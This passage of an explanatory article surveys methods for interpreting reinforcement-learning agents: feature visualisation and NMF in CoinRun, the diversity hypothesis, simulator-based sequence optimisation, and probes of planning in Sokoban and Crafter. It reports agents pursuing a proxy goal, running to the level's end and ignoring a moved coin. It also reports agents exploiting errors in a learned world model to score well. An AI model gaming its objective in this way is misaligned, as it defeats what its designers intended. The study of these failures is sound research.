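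The prediction was correct, but the missing collisions have two possible causes. The value function may not have treated pedestrians as a danger, or the generator may have been unable to draw a situation that was rare in its training data. The generator could produce some new frames, since 73% of the samples differed from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But rearranged cars and buildings count as new by that measure, so it doesn't show that the generator could depict an accident. The team had also built the two worlds to produce this weakness.

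### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision*, by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), is the most detailed study of a game-playing network. It used the game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Touching any of the enemies, buzzsaws or lava in between ends the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

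The network has five convolutional layers and receives one frame of 64 by 64 pixels. It has no memory, but two small squares in the top left corner of the frame show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, so one frame contains most of what the agent needs. The network outputs a policy over nine actions and a value function, which here is effectively the probability of finishing the level, slightly reduced if the coin is far away. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed about one level in 200.

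Activation maximisation gave recognisable patterns for the first layer. For every later layer it gave only featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried to improve the images in several ways:

- They made the random shifts larger and smaller. Rotation and scaling were less suitable, because frames of the game never appear rotated or enlarged.
- They penalised first-layer activations, because the images contained many extreme colours such as pure red or black. The area of extreme colour shrank, but the images were no clearer.
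- They changed the target, for example to combinations of channels or to the activations of a real frame, which the program then exaggerated.
- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics.
- They added noise to the training frames, both independently for each pixel and in larger patches.
- They briefly tried adversarial training.

None of this had any noticeable effect. The network's design is also an unlikely cause, because the team had avoided max pooling and overlapping pooling windows, which can put regular patterns into the gradient.

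"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that the method fails because the game CoinRun requires very little visual ability. The game contains only a few kinds of object, each drawn in a few fixed ways. Suppose the coin is the only thing in the game with a yellow pixel above a brown one. A neuron that responds to this pair of pixels would then detect coins perfectly in the game. But an image optimised to activate the neuron needs only yellow above brown, so it doesn't have to look like a coin. The same shortcut would often fail in photographs, where yellow and brown occur together in many other things.

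Two mistakes by the trained network fit this explanation. In one frame, the value function rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin and was next to a wall. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network's buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was crouching in front of a mottled background.

The failure of random graphics is harder to explain, because more varied graphics should have helped at least a little if a lack of visual variety were the whole problem. Hilton and colleagues reply that the agent could still solve the altered game with simple shortcuts, so the important factor may be how much variety the task forces the network to handle. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because one can describe any change that fails as the wrong kind of variety. Their remedies also don't include a generative model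 of game frames, although Rupprecht and colleagues had obtained readable pictures with one. The CoinRun result therefore shows that general-purpose regularisers failed, not that every form of optimisation would.

### Grouping real frames instead

Hilton and colleagues turned to dataset examples. They ran a few thousand frames from the agent's play through the network and used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find groups of channels that tend to be active together. The method approximates a table of activations A as the product of two smaller tables:

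A ≈ WH

Each row of A lists the activations of all 32 channels at one position in one frame. Each row of H is a direction, which is a fixed combination of channels, and W records how much of each direction is present at each position. For example, with three channels and the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), activations of (4, 2, 0) are two units of the first direction, and (2, 2, 3) is one unit of each. None of the numbers can be negative, so directions can't cancel each other, and each tends to correspond to a separate part of the scene. NMF uses fewer directions than there are channels, while a sparse autoencoder usually uses more.

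For each direction, the team displayed the patches of frames that activated it most. In the third convolutional layer, they could label most of 16 directions by eye, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving right, and the left and right ends of platforms. Some labels were uncertain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The network therefore contained recognisable features, although optimisation had failed to show them. Most of the directions were almost entirely one channel, so the grouping mainly picked out the relevant channels.

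Position also mattered more than it does in photographs, because the character is always in the centre of the frame and the speed squares are always in the corner. A feature can therefore respond to one thing in the corner and something unrelated elsewhere. The team searched for the strongest example at each position separately and found that the coin feature also responded to the speed square when the character was running right at full speed.

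The groups were more useful when the team applied NMF to attributions, which show how much each activation contributes to the value function. They used a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where a is the list of activations and F computes the value from them. Multiplying an activation by the gradient at its present level can miss a contribution that has levelled off. If F(a) = min(a, 1) and a is 2, for example, the gradient is zero, so that product is zero too. Integrated gradients averages the gradient on the way from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies by 2 to give 1, the full amount by which the activation raised the value.

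The team coloured each frame by these attributions and replayed the agent's failures step by step, and could usually see what had gone wrong. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw by passing in front of it. The agent, which has no memory, jumped too far and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

### Removing a feature

Labels such as "buzzsaw" came from looking at patches, so they needed a test. Hilton and colleagues removed single features from the network and counted how the new agent failed. If v is the feature's direction, the matrix

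P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes it from any list of activations and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. With v = (1, 0), for example, (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The team built P into the weights of the next layer, so that the rest of the network no longer received the feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

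| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures from buzzsaws became more than 30 times as common, and other failures did not increase. Removing the feature for enemies moving left mainly increased failures from those enemies. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, but by less, which may be due to enemies that changed direction. These results are strong evidence that the two features do what their labels suggest, because the failures that increased were mainly the ones expected from the labels.

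The last row shows that the account of buzzsaws is incomplete. Making buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures than removing the feature did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Even by repeating the edit, the team could reach only about half the effect of invisibility without damaging the agent's other abilities.

### The diversity hypothesis

Nearly all the recognisable features were in the third convolutional layer, where the network locates objects. CoinRun's level generator varies the positions of objects, but colours and shapes come from a small fixed set, which the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised. The rules of the game never change, and the team could not interpret the mixtures of objects in the later layers.

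Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops features people can interpret when its training data is varied enough, and rarely does otherwise. The data has to vary at the same level of abstraction as the features, such as the level of objects. They reason that a network trained on data with little variety can memorise it and doesn't need general features, and they expect only general features to make sense to people. They don't claim that variety is always enough, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

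To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 100,000, and tested each network on new levels. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network on whether the feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks and, for the ratings, over both researchers.

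| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, but those trained on few levels had not learned to play the game in general. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value function rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects.

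The trend is clear, but the ratings are a weak measure. The researchers tried to rate features without knowing how many levels each network had trained on, but the smoothness of the value function could reveal it. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The rating method also creates part of the link between interpretability and performance on new levels, because the raters marked down features that relied on the background, and that reliance can make a network fail on new levels. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

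Even if the ratings are right, they concern the features that dataset examples revealed. The experiment did not test whether more variety makes optimised images readable. The network with random graphics came closest to testing this, and its images were no better.

No one appears to have published a repetition of the experiment with other games or stricter ratings, and later work offers only indirect evidence. In *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on small DQN networks that played Ms. Pac-Man. The autoencoders produced some interpretable features, but fewer than one would expect from work on language models, and more "dead" dictionary items that never became active. Across 24 networks, the best players consistently used about 400 to 550 items, although the autoencoders had room for more. These results would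 make sense if a simple game needs few features, but DuPlessie also considers whether the autoencoders worked badly. The study did not vary the diversity of the game, so it can't separate the two explanations.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies robot controllers that turn images and written instructions into movements. It warns that these controllers need not form clean concepts that carry over between tasks, so researchers shouldn't expect a sparse autoencoder to find perfectly separate ones. If that is right, varied images may not be enough to produce such concepts, because a network can choose movements well without dividing up the world as people do.

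### The coin and the wall

Hilton and colleagues had found a feature that responded to coins and usually raised the value function, but later tests suggest that the agent was not trying to reach the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same.

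Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that such an agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may be due to the agent's skill at avoiding enemies and lava. In one example, the agent kept jumping against the wall at the end of the level with the coin in plain view behind it.

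Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function. Across 950 frames from different stages of the game, the value was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the final wall. The value was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases the agent ran through the wall. The policy had apparently learned to go right, while the value function had learned to predict a reward at the wall.

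In the original game, a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that the training data therefore don't determine how much of the value a network attributes to each. If the value should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, three for the coin and minus one for the wall, or nothing for the coin and two for the wall. All three networks would behave identically on the training levels.

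When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a new level. CoinRun's ordinary levels vary endlessly in layout but never in where the coin is placed. So if the diversity hypothesis is right, the kind of variety matters as well as the amount.

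Langosco's team also applied the CoinRun interface to frames in which the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer raised the value function, and no feature seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. Jacob Hilton replied that the team had used a slightly different version of the game, without the speed squares, so the frames were less familiar to the network than the team had realised. The comparison could not show whether the coin feature had become less active or had stayed as active but affected the value function less.

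Hilton also pointed out that the dataset examples can be misleading because they show only the frames that activate a feature most. If coins add even a little to a feature's activation, most of its top examples may contain a coin. Similarly, every example for the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained a buzzsaw, but during play the feature was often active for platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

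## What more is needed for agents that act and remember over time?

The CoinRun agent that jumped into a hidden buzzsaw had no memory. Many agents do have one, because they use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the frame at step t and hₜ is the hidden state. A neuron in the hidden state responds to a history and not just to one frame. Suppose bₜ is 1 when the frame shows a buzzsaw and 0 otherwise, and a neuron computes

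mₜ = max(bₜ, 0.9mₜ₋₁)

If an enemy then hides the buzzsaw, m falls only to 0.9, and to 0.81 a step later. At the start of a level, when memory is empty, the same frame gives m = 0. An image optimised for this neuron would show a buzzsaw, so the neuron would look like an ordinary buzzsaw detector. Another neuron might compute max(0, mₜ₋₁ − bₜ), which is positive when a buzzsaw has just disappeared. No image can activate that neuron when memory is empty.

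Memory inside the network is the easier part of the problem, because a program can backpropagate from a neuron through earlier hidden states to earlier frames, and can optimise several frames together. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) provides related tools that show which pixels from past frames persist in memory and affect the policy.

### Memory outside the network

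An agent's actions also change what it sees next. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article, gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light comes on and activates the agent's visual neurons, although the network has no connection from the neurons that chose the action to those that respond to light. Backpropagation from a visual neuron reaches the bright frame, but it can't continue through the switch and the lamp, because most environments supply no gradient. It therefore misses that the neuron activated partly because the agent saw the switch in an earlier frame and pressed it.

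An environment can also store information that the agent later uses, which the draft calls external memory. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a clear case in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent in Crafter earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, so less reward remains as the game goes on. Their agent had no memory, yet its value function fell as it completed achievements. They suspected it was using the inventory, which appears in every observation, as a record of progress. To test this, they swapped the inventories of early and late states. The late inventory lowered the value in both states for 89.1% of pairs.

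Optimising several frames freely does not account for external memory. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such and colleagues optimised four frames together, but they did not require the second frame to follow from the first, or from what the agent would have done. This kind of search could produce frames in which the agent presses the switch and the room stays dark. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a generator that kept images realistic, but it produced only single frames.

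### Putting the agent inside a simulated game

Lee Sharkey and collaborators, whose method the draft describes, replaced the game with a neural network that imitates it. They built on Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017), whose *Recurrent Environment Simulators* could predict hundreds of steps of Atari games, car racing and 3D mazes from an agent's actions. Sharkey's team trained a variational autoencoder on whole sequences of CoinRun, so that one latent vector z stands for a sequence instead of a frame. The agent sits inside the decoder with its weights fixed, and training adjusts only the network around it. In outline, each step of a generated sequence is

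aₜ = π(hₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(eₜ, aₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = d(eₜ₊₁)

where π chooses the agent's action a, e is the simulator's own hidden state, g updates it, and d draws the next frame. The agent then updates its memory with that frame. Every part is differentiable, so a gradient can now pass from a frame back to the action that helped to produce it.

The simulator has to imitate the game, not the agent's habits. If it had learned only that the agent usually jumps over buzzsaws, it might show a jump whatever the agent did. The team therefore also ran the simulator with an untrained agent and with a program that only jumps to the right. The draft reports that the game's behaviour stayed roughly realistic with both, but gives no measurements.

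As with the image generators, the program then adjusts only z, to maximise or minimise a quantity it can compute from the resulting sequence. Slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, which Sharkey presented, list four kinds of target:

- the value function over the sequence, at its highest or lowest
- the value in the second half of the sequence minus the value in the first half
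- a chosen series of actions, scored by the percentage the agent gets right
- the activation of one neuron in the agent's hidden state

The second target shows most clearly why a sequence is useful. If the value is 0.9 in the first half and 0.3 in the second, the difference is −0.6, and the sequence may show what went wrong in between, while a single low-value frame could show only that the agent is in trouble.

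### What the optimised sequences showed

The method produced sequences for single hidden neurons, but most of these neurons remained hard to interpret. Memory and external feedback therefore can't be the only reasons feature visualisation fails on such agents. Sharkey's team suspected that the neurons respond to mixtures of features, as many neurons do in animals performing tasks.

They next looked for directions in the hidden state using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. Sequences optimised for combined directions looked more meaningful. This agrees with some of the evidence on image classifiers, but the result is still weak because the draft has a placeholder where it should name the features these directions represent.

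The team also used attribution to connect the directions to actions. If v is a direction, h is the hidden state and a is an action's score, the dot product of v with the gradient ∂a/∂h shows whether moving h along v would make the action more likely. In one sequence, the agent jumped over a buzzsaw at the twentieth step. Just before the jump, both the buzzsaw's pixels and a direction associated with buzzsaws contributed to the decision.

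To test such labels, they edited the agent's hidden state. Whenever it would have moved in the buzzsaw direction, they instead moved it in the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws "much more often". This would be good evidence for the labels, but the draft gives no statistics, only a note to add them. A second test is harder to follow. They used the direction for a plain chasm in place of the one for a chasm with an island, and more agents died in chasms. The draft's explanation is that the agent expected to land on an island, which would fit the opposite replacement better.

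*Saliency as causality* also lists several limits of the method:

- The simulator was imperfect even after the team had simplified the game by making all backgrounds black. Some sequences continued after the agent had reached the coin.
- CaveFlyer, a game with more complicated behaviour, seemed out of reach for a simulator of that size, although the team did not finish training one.
- The sequences contain only the agent's most probable action at each step, so they leave out anything it does less often.
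- The agent itself must be differentiable.
- The team analysed only the hidden state, which is one layer of the agent, and chose the behaviours by hand.

### Errors in the simulator

The search can also exploit errors in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the game Doom. Such an agent can easily find a policy that scores well in the model but fails in the real game, usually by reaching situations the model has not learned to predict. Sharkey's team kept the agent fixed and optimised only z, which gives the search less freedom, but it could still select a sequence in which the simulator goes wrong. A researcher who finds a surprising sequence should therefore recreate the situation in the real game.

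Simulators, which researchers now call world models, have improved greatly since Sharkey's team built theirs, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) with 1,024 units. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that backpropagate through a world model, as the team did, but they do so to train a policy, not to interpret one. No completed study appears to have used a modern world model to optimise sequences for an agent's neurons.

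Such a study would need more than better pictures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the errors robot policies make, the stage of a task at which those errors occur, and the small changes to a scene that turn success into failure. All three matter to someone searching for a sudden drop in value, and the tests revealed substantial gaps.

Some agents already contain a world model, which the draft suggests researchers might use as part of the simulator. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) examines the sequences that one such agent, DreamerV2, generates internally. Starting from a real observation, the agent predicts its future states, actions, rewards and values. These predicted sequences, or "dreams", may differ from what would happen in the game.

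### Decoding the hidden state

Researchers can work around the environment's lack of a gradient by recording a real agent and training a second network to decode its hidden state. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018), a decoder used an agent's memory to estimate its position and direction. The estimate at first covered many possible positions, then narrowed to three neighbouring states when the agent saw the top wall at step 32. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) also decoded a top-down map of the surroundings, although the agent had only a first-person view.

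An optimised input shows what could strongly activate a neuron, whereas these pictures show what the whole hidden state contains at one moment, after a real history. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) supports this use of decoders, as it found that the hidden states of trained agents contain a lot of information about the probable state of the environment, and that the agents update this information with each action and observation.

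Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, tried to decode situations that a network had worked out but never seen. They used a recurrent network, not an agent. It received the first state of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and learned to output the fourth. They then passed the network's intermediate hidden states through its own output decoder to see whether they contained the game's second and third states.

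A match required at least 95% of the pixels to be correct. With three steps, the average score was 0.99 out of 1, so the network had evidently worked through the game one state at a time. However, the team had made the network easier to read by also training the encoder and decoder to reproduce the first state. Without that training, the score was 0.56.

Decoders can also add plausible details, as learned priors do. When the network had only two steps to predict three steps of the game, training the decoder to produce realistic states raised the score from 0.15 to 0.71. The researchers knew the true intermediate states, so they could tell the improvement was real. The method failed on a chess network, for which nobody knows the correct intermediate states. *Visualizing neural network planning*, a post about the same work, suggests that such networks plan with abstract representations that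 a decoder of board positions cannot read.

### Plans in Sokoban

Studies of agents that play Sokoban have given clearer results. In this puzzle, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a network called DRC, which has three recurrent convolutional layers and applies them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one position for every square of the board.

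In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the activation probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predicted routes became more accurate when the team made the agent wait five steps before acting.

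These results show that the network contains a plan, but not that it uses it. The team therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations at chosen squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

where g is the list of 32 activations at a square and wₖ is the probe's direction for a prediction such as "the agent never steps here". They added this direction along the short route, and added another at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the longer route.

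| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied widely, but the trained probes clearly had a specific effect. However, the levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels. Their probe for boxes predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations to change its prediction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when any of three alternative directions counted. The probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, with an F1 score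 (a measure of accuracy) of 72.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for boxes. But the same kind of edit worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count. Information that a probe can detect may therefore have little direct influence on what the agent does.

The plan also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. The plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Giving the agent six steps to wait at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to walk around while its network computed a plan. An image of a single position would not have explained this behaviour.

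### Reading the planner from its weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan directly in single channels, without needing probes. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The hidden neurons in CoinRun, by contrast, are obscure. The difference may be partly because DRC's memory has the same layout as the board.

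The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6, so the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. The "box right" channel first becomes active at the two ends of this route, squares 1 and 5. One set of weights extends the activity forwards and another extends it backwards. After one round, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, and after two rounds the halves meet at square 3. A wall produces a negative value, which the same weights pass back along the route until the route is erased. If two routes remain, they suppress each other until only the stronger one is left.

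Several tests support this account. Erasing what the 59 route-holding channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference in number explains only part of the gap. Strengthening the weights that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other separately trained networks.

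The weights also showed that the channels do not record how long a route is, even though training penalised every step. The agent tends to take the shorter route because that route's two halves meet first. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one. An optimised sequence might show the agent taking short routes, but not that it does so without measuring their length.

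The account is still partial, because the team could not label 21 of the 96 channels. Sokoban is also unusually convenient to study, because its plans consist of moves on a visible grid. Where the features are less obvious, sparse autoencoders may help find them. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) followed such features while an agent worked out a hidden rule for sorting shapes into buckets. When the game rejected a triangle in bucket 2, the agent tried bucket 3, and the active features changed from "triangle" and "bucket 2" to "triangle" and "bucket 3". The features tracked the agent's choices, but this alone does not show that they caused those choices.

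### Editing the game and studying behaviour

Researchers can also change the environment rather than the network. In Crafter, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and the pickaxe. They left out states in which the agent could have made the pickaxe on the spot. The value was highest with both objects in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. This shows that the value function responds to the combination and not merely to diamonds, which a single optimised image containing both objects could not show. However, the method tests only the changes that researchers think to make.

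Watching the same agent play revealed behaviour that these edits would not have suggested. It ended 69% of its games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas starving gradually cost it reward. Its value function was negative just before it walked into the lava in about 72% of cases. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected more diamonds.

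Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, argue for studying behaviour and neural activity together, as biologists do with animals. Their recurrent agents looked for food and water and avoided predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, but could see only a small part of it. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. A statistical model of these choices showed that the agents preferred recently visited places and avoided those where they had met more predators. These patterns extend over hundreds of steps, so a short optimised sequence would probably not reveal them.

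The team then used linear decoders to look for the memory behind this behaviour. From the hidden state at one moment, the decoders estimated the agent's position 50 to 100 steps earlier or later more accurately than chance. However, the team had also trained these agents to report their own position. Without that extra training, the agents did worse in large arenas, and the decoders performed no better than chance.
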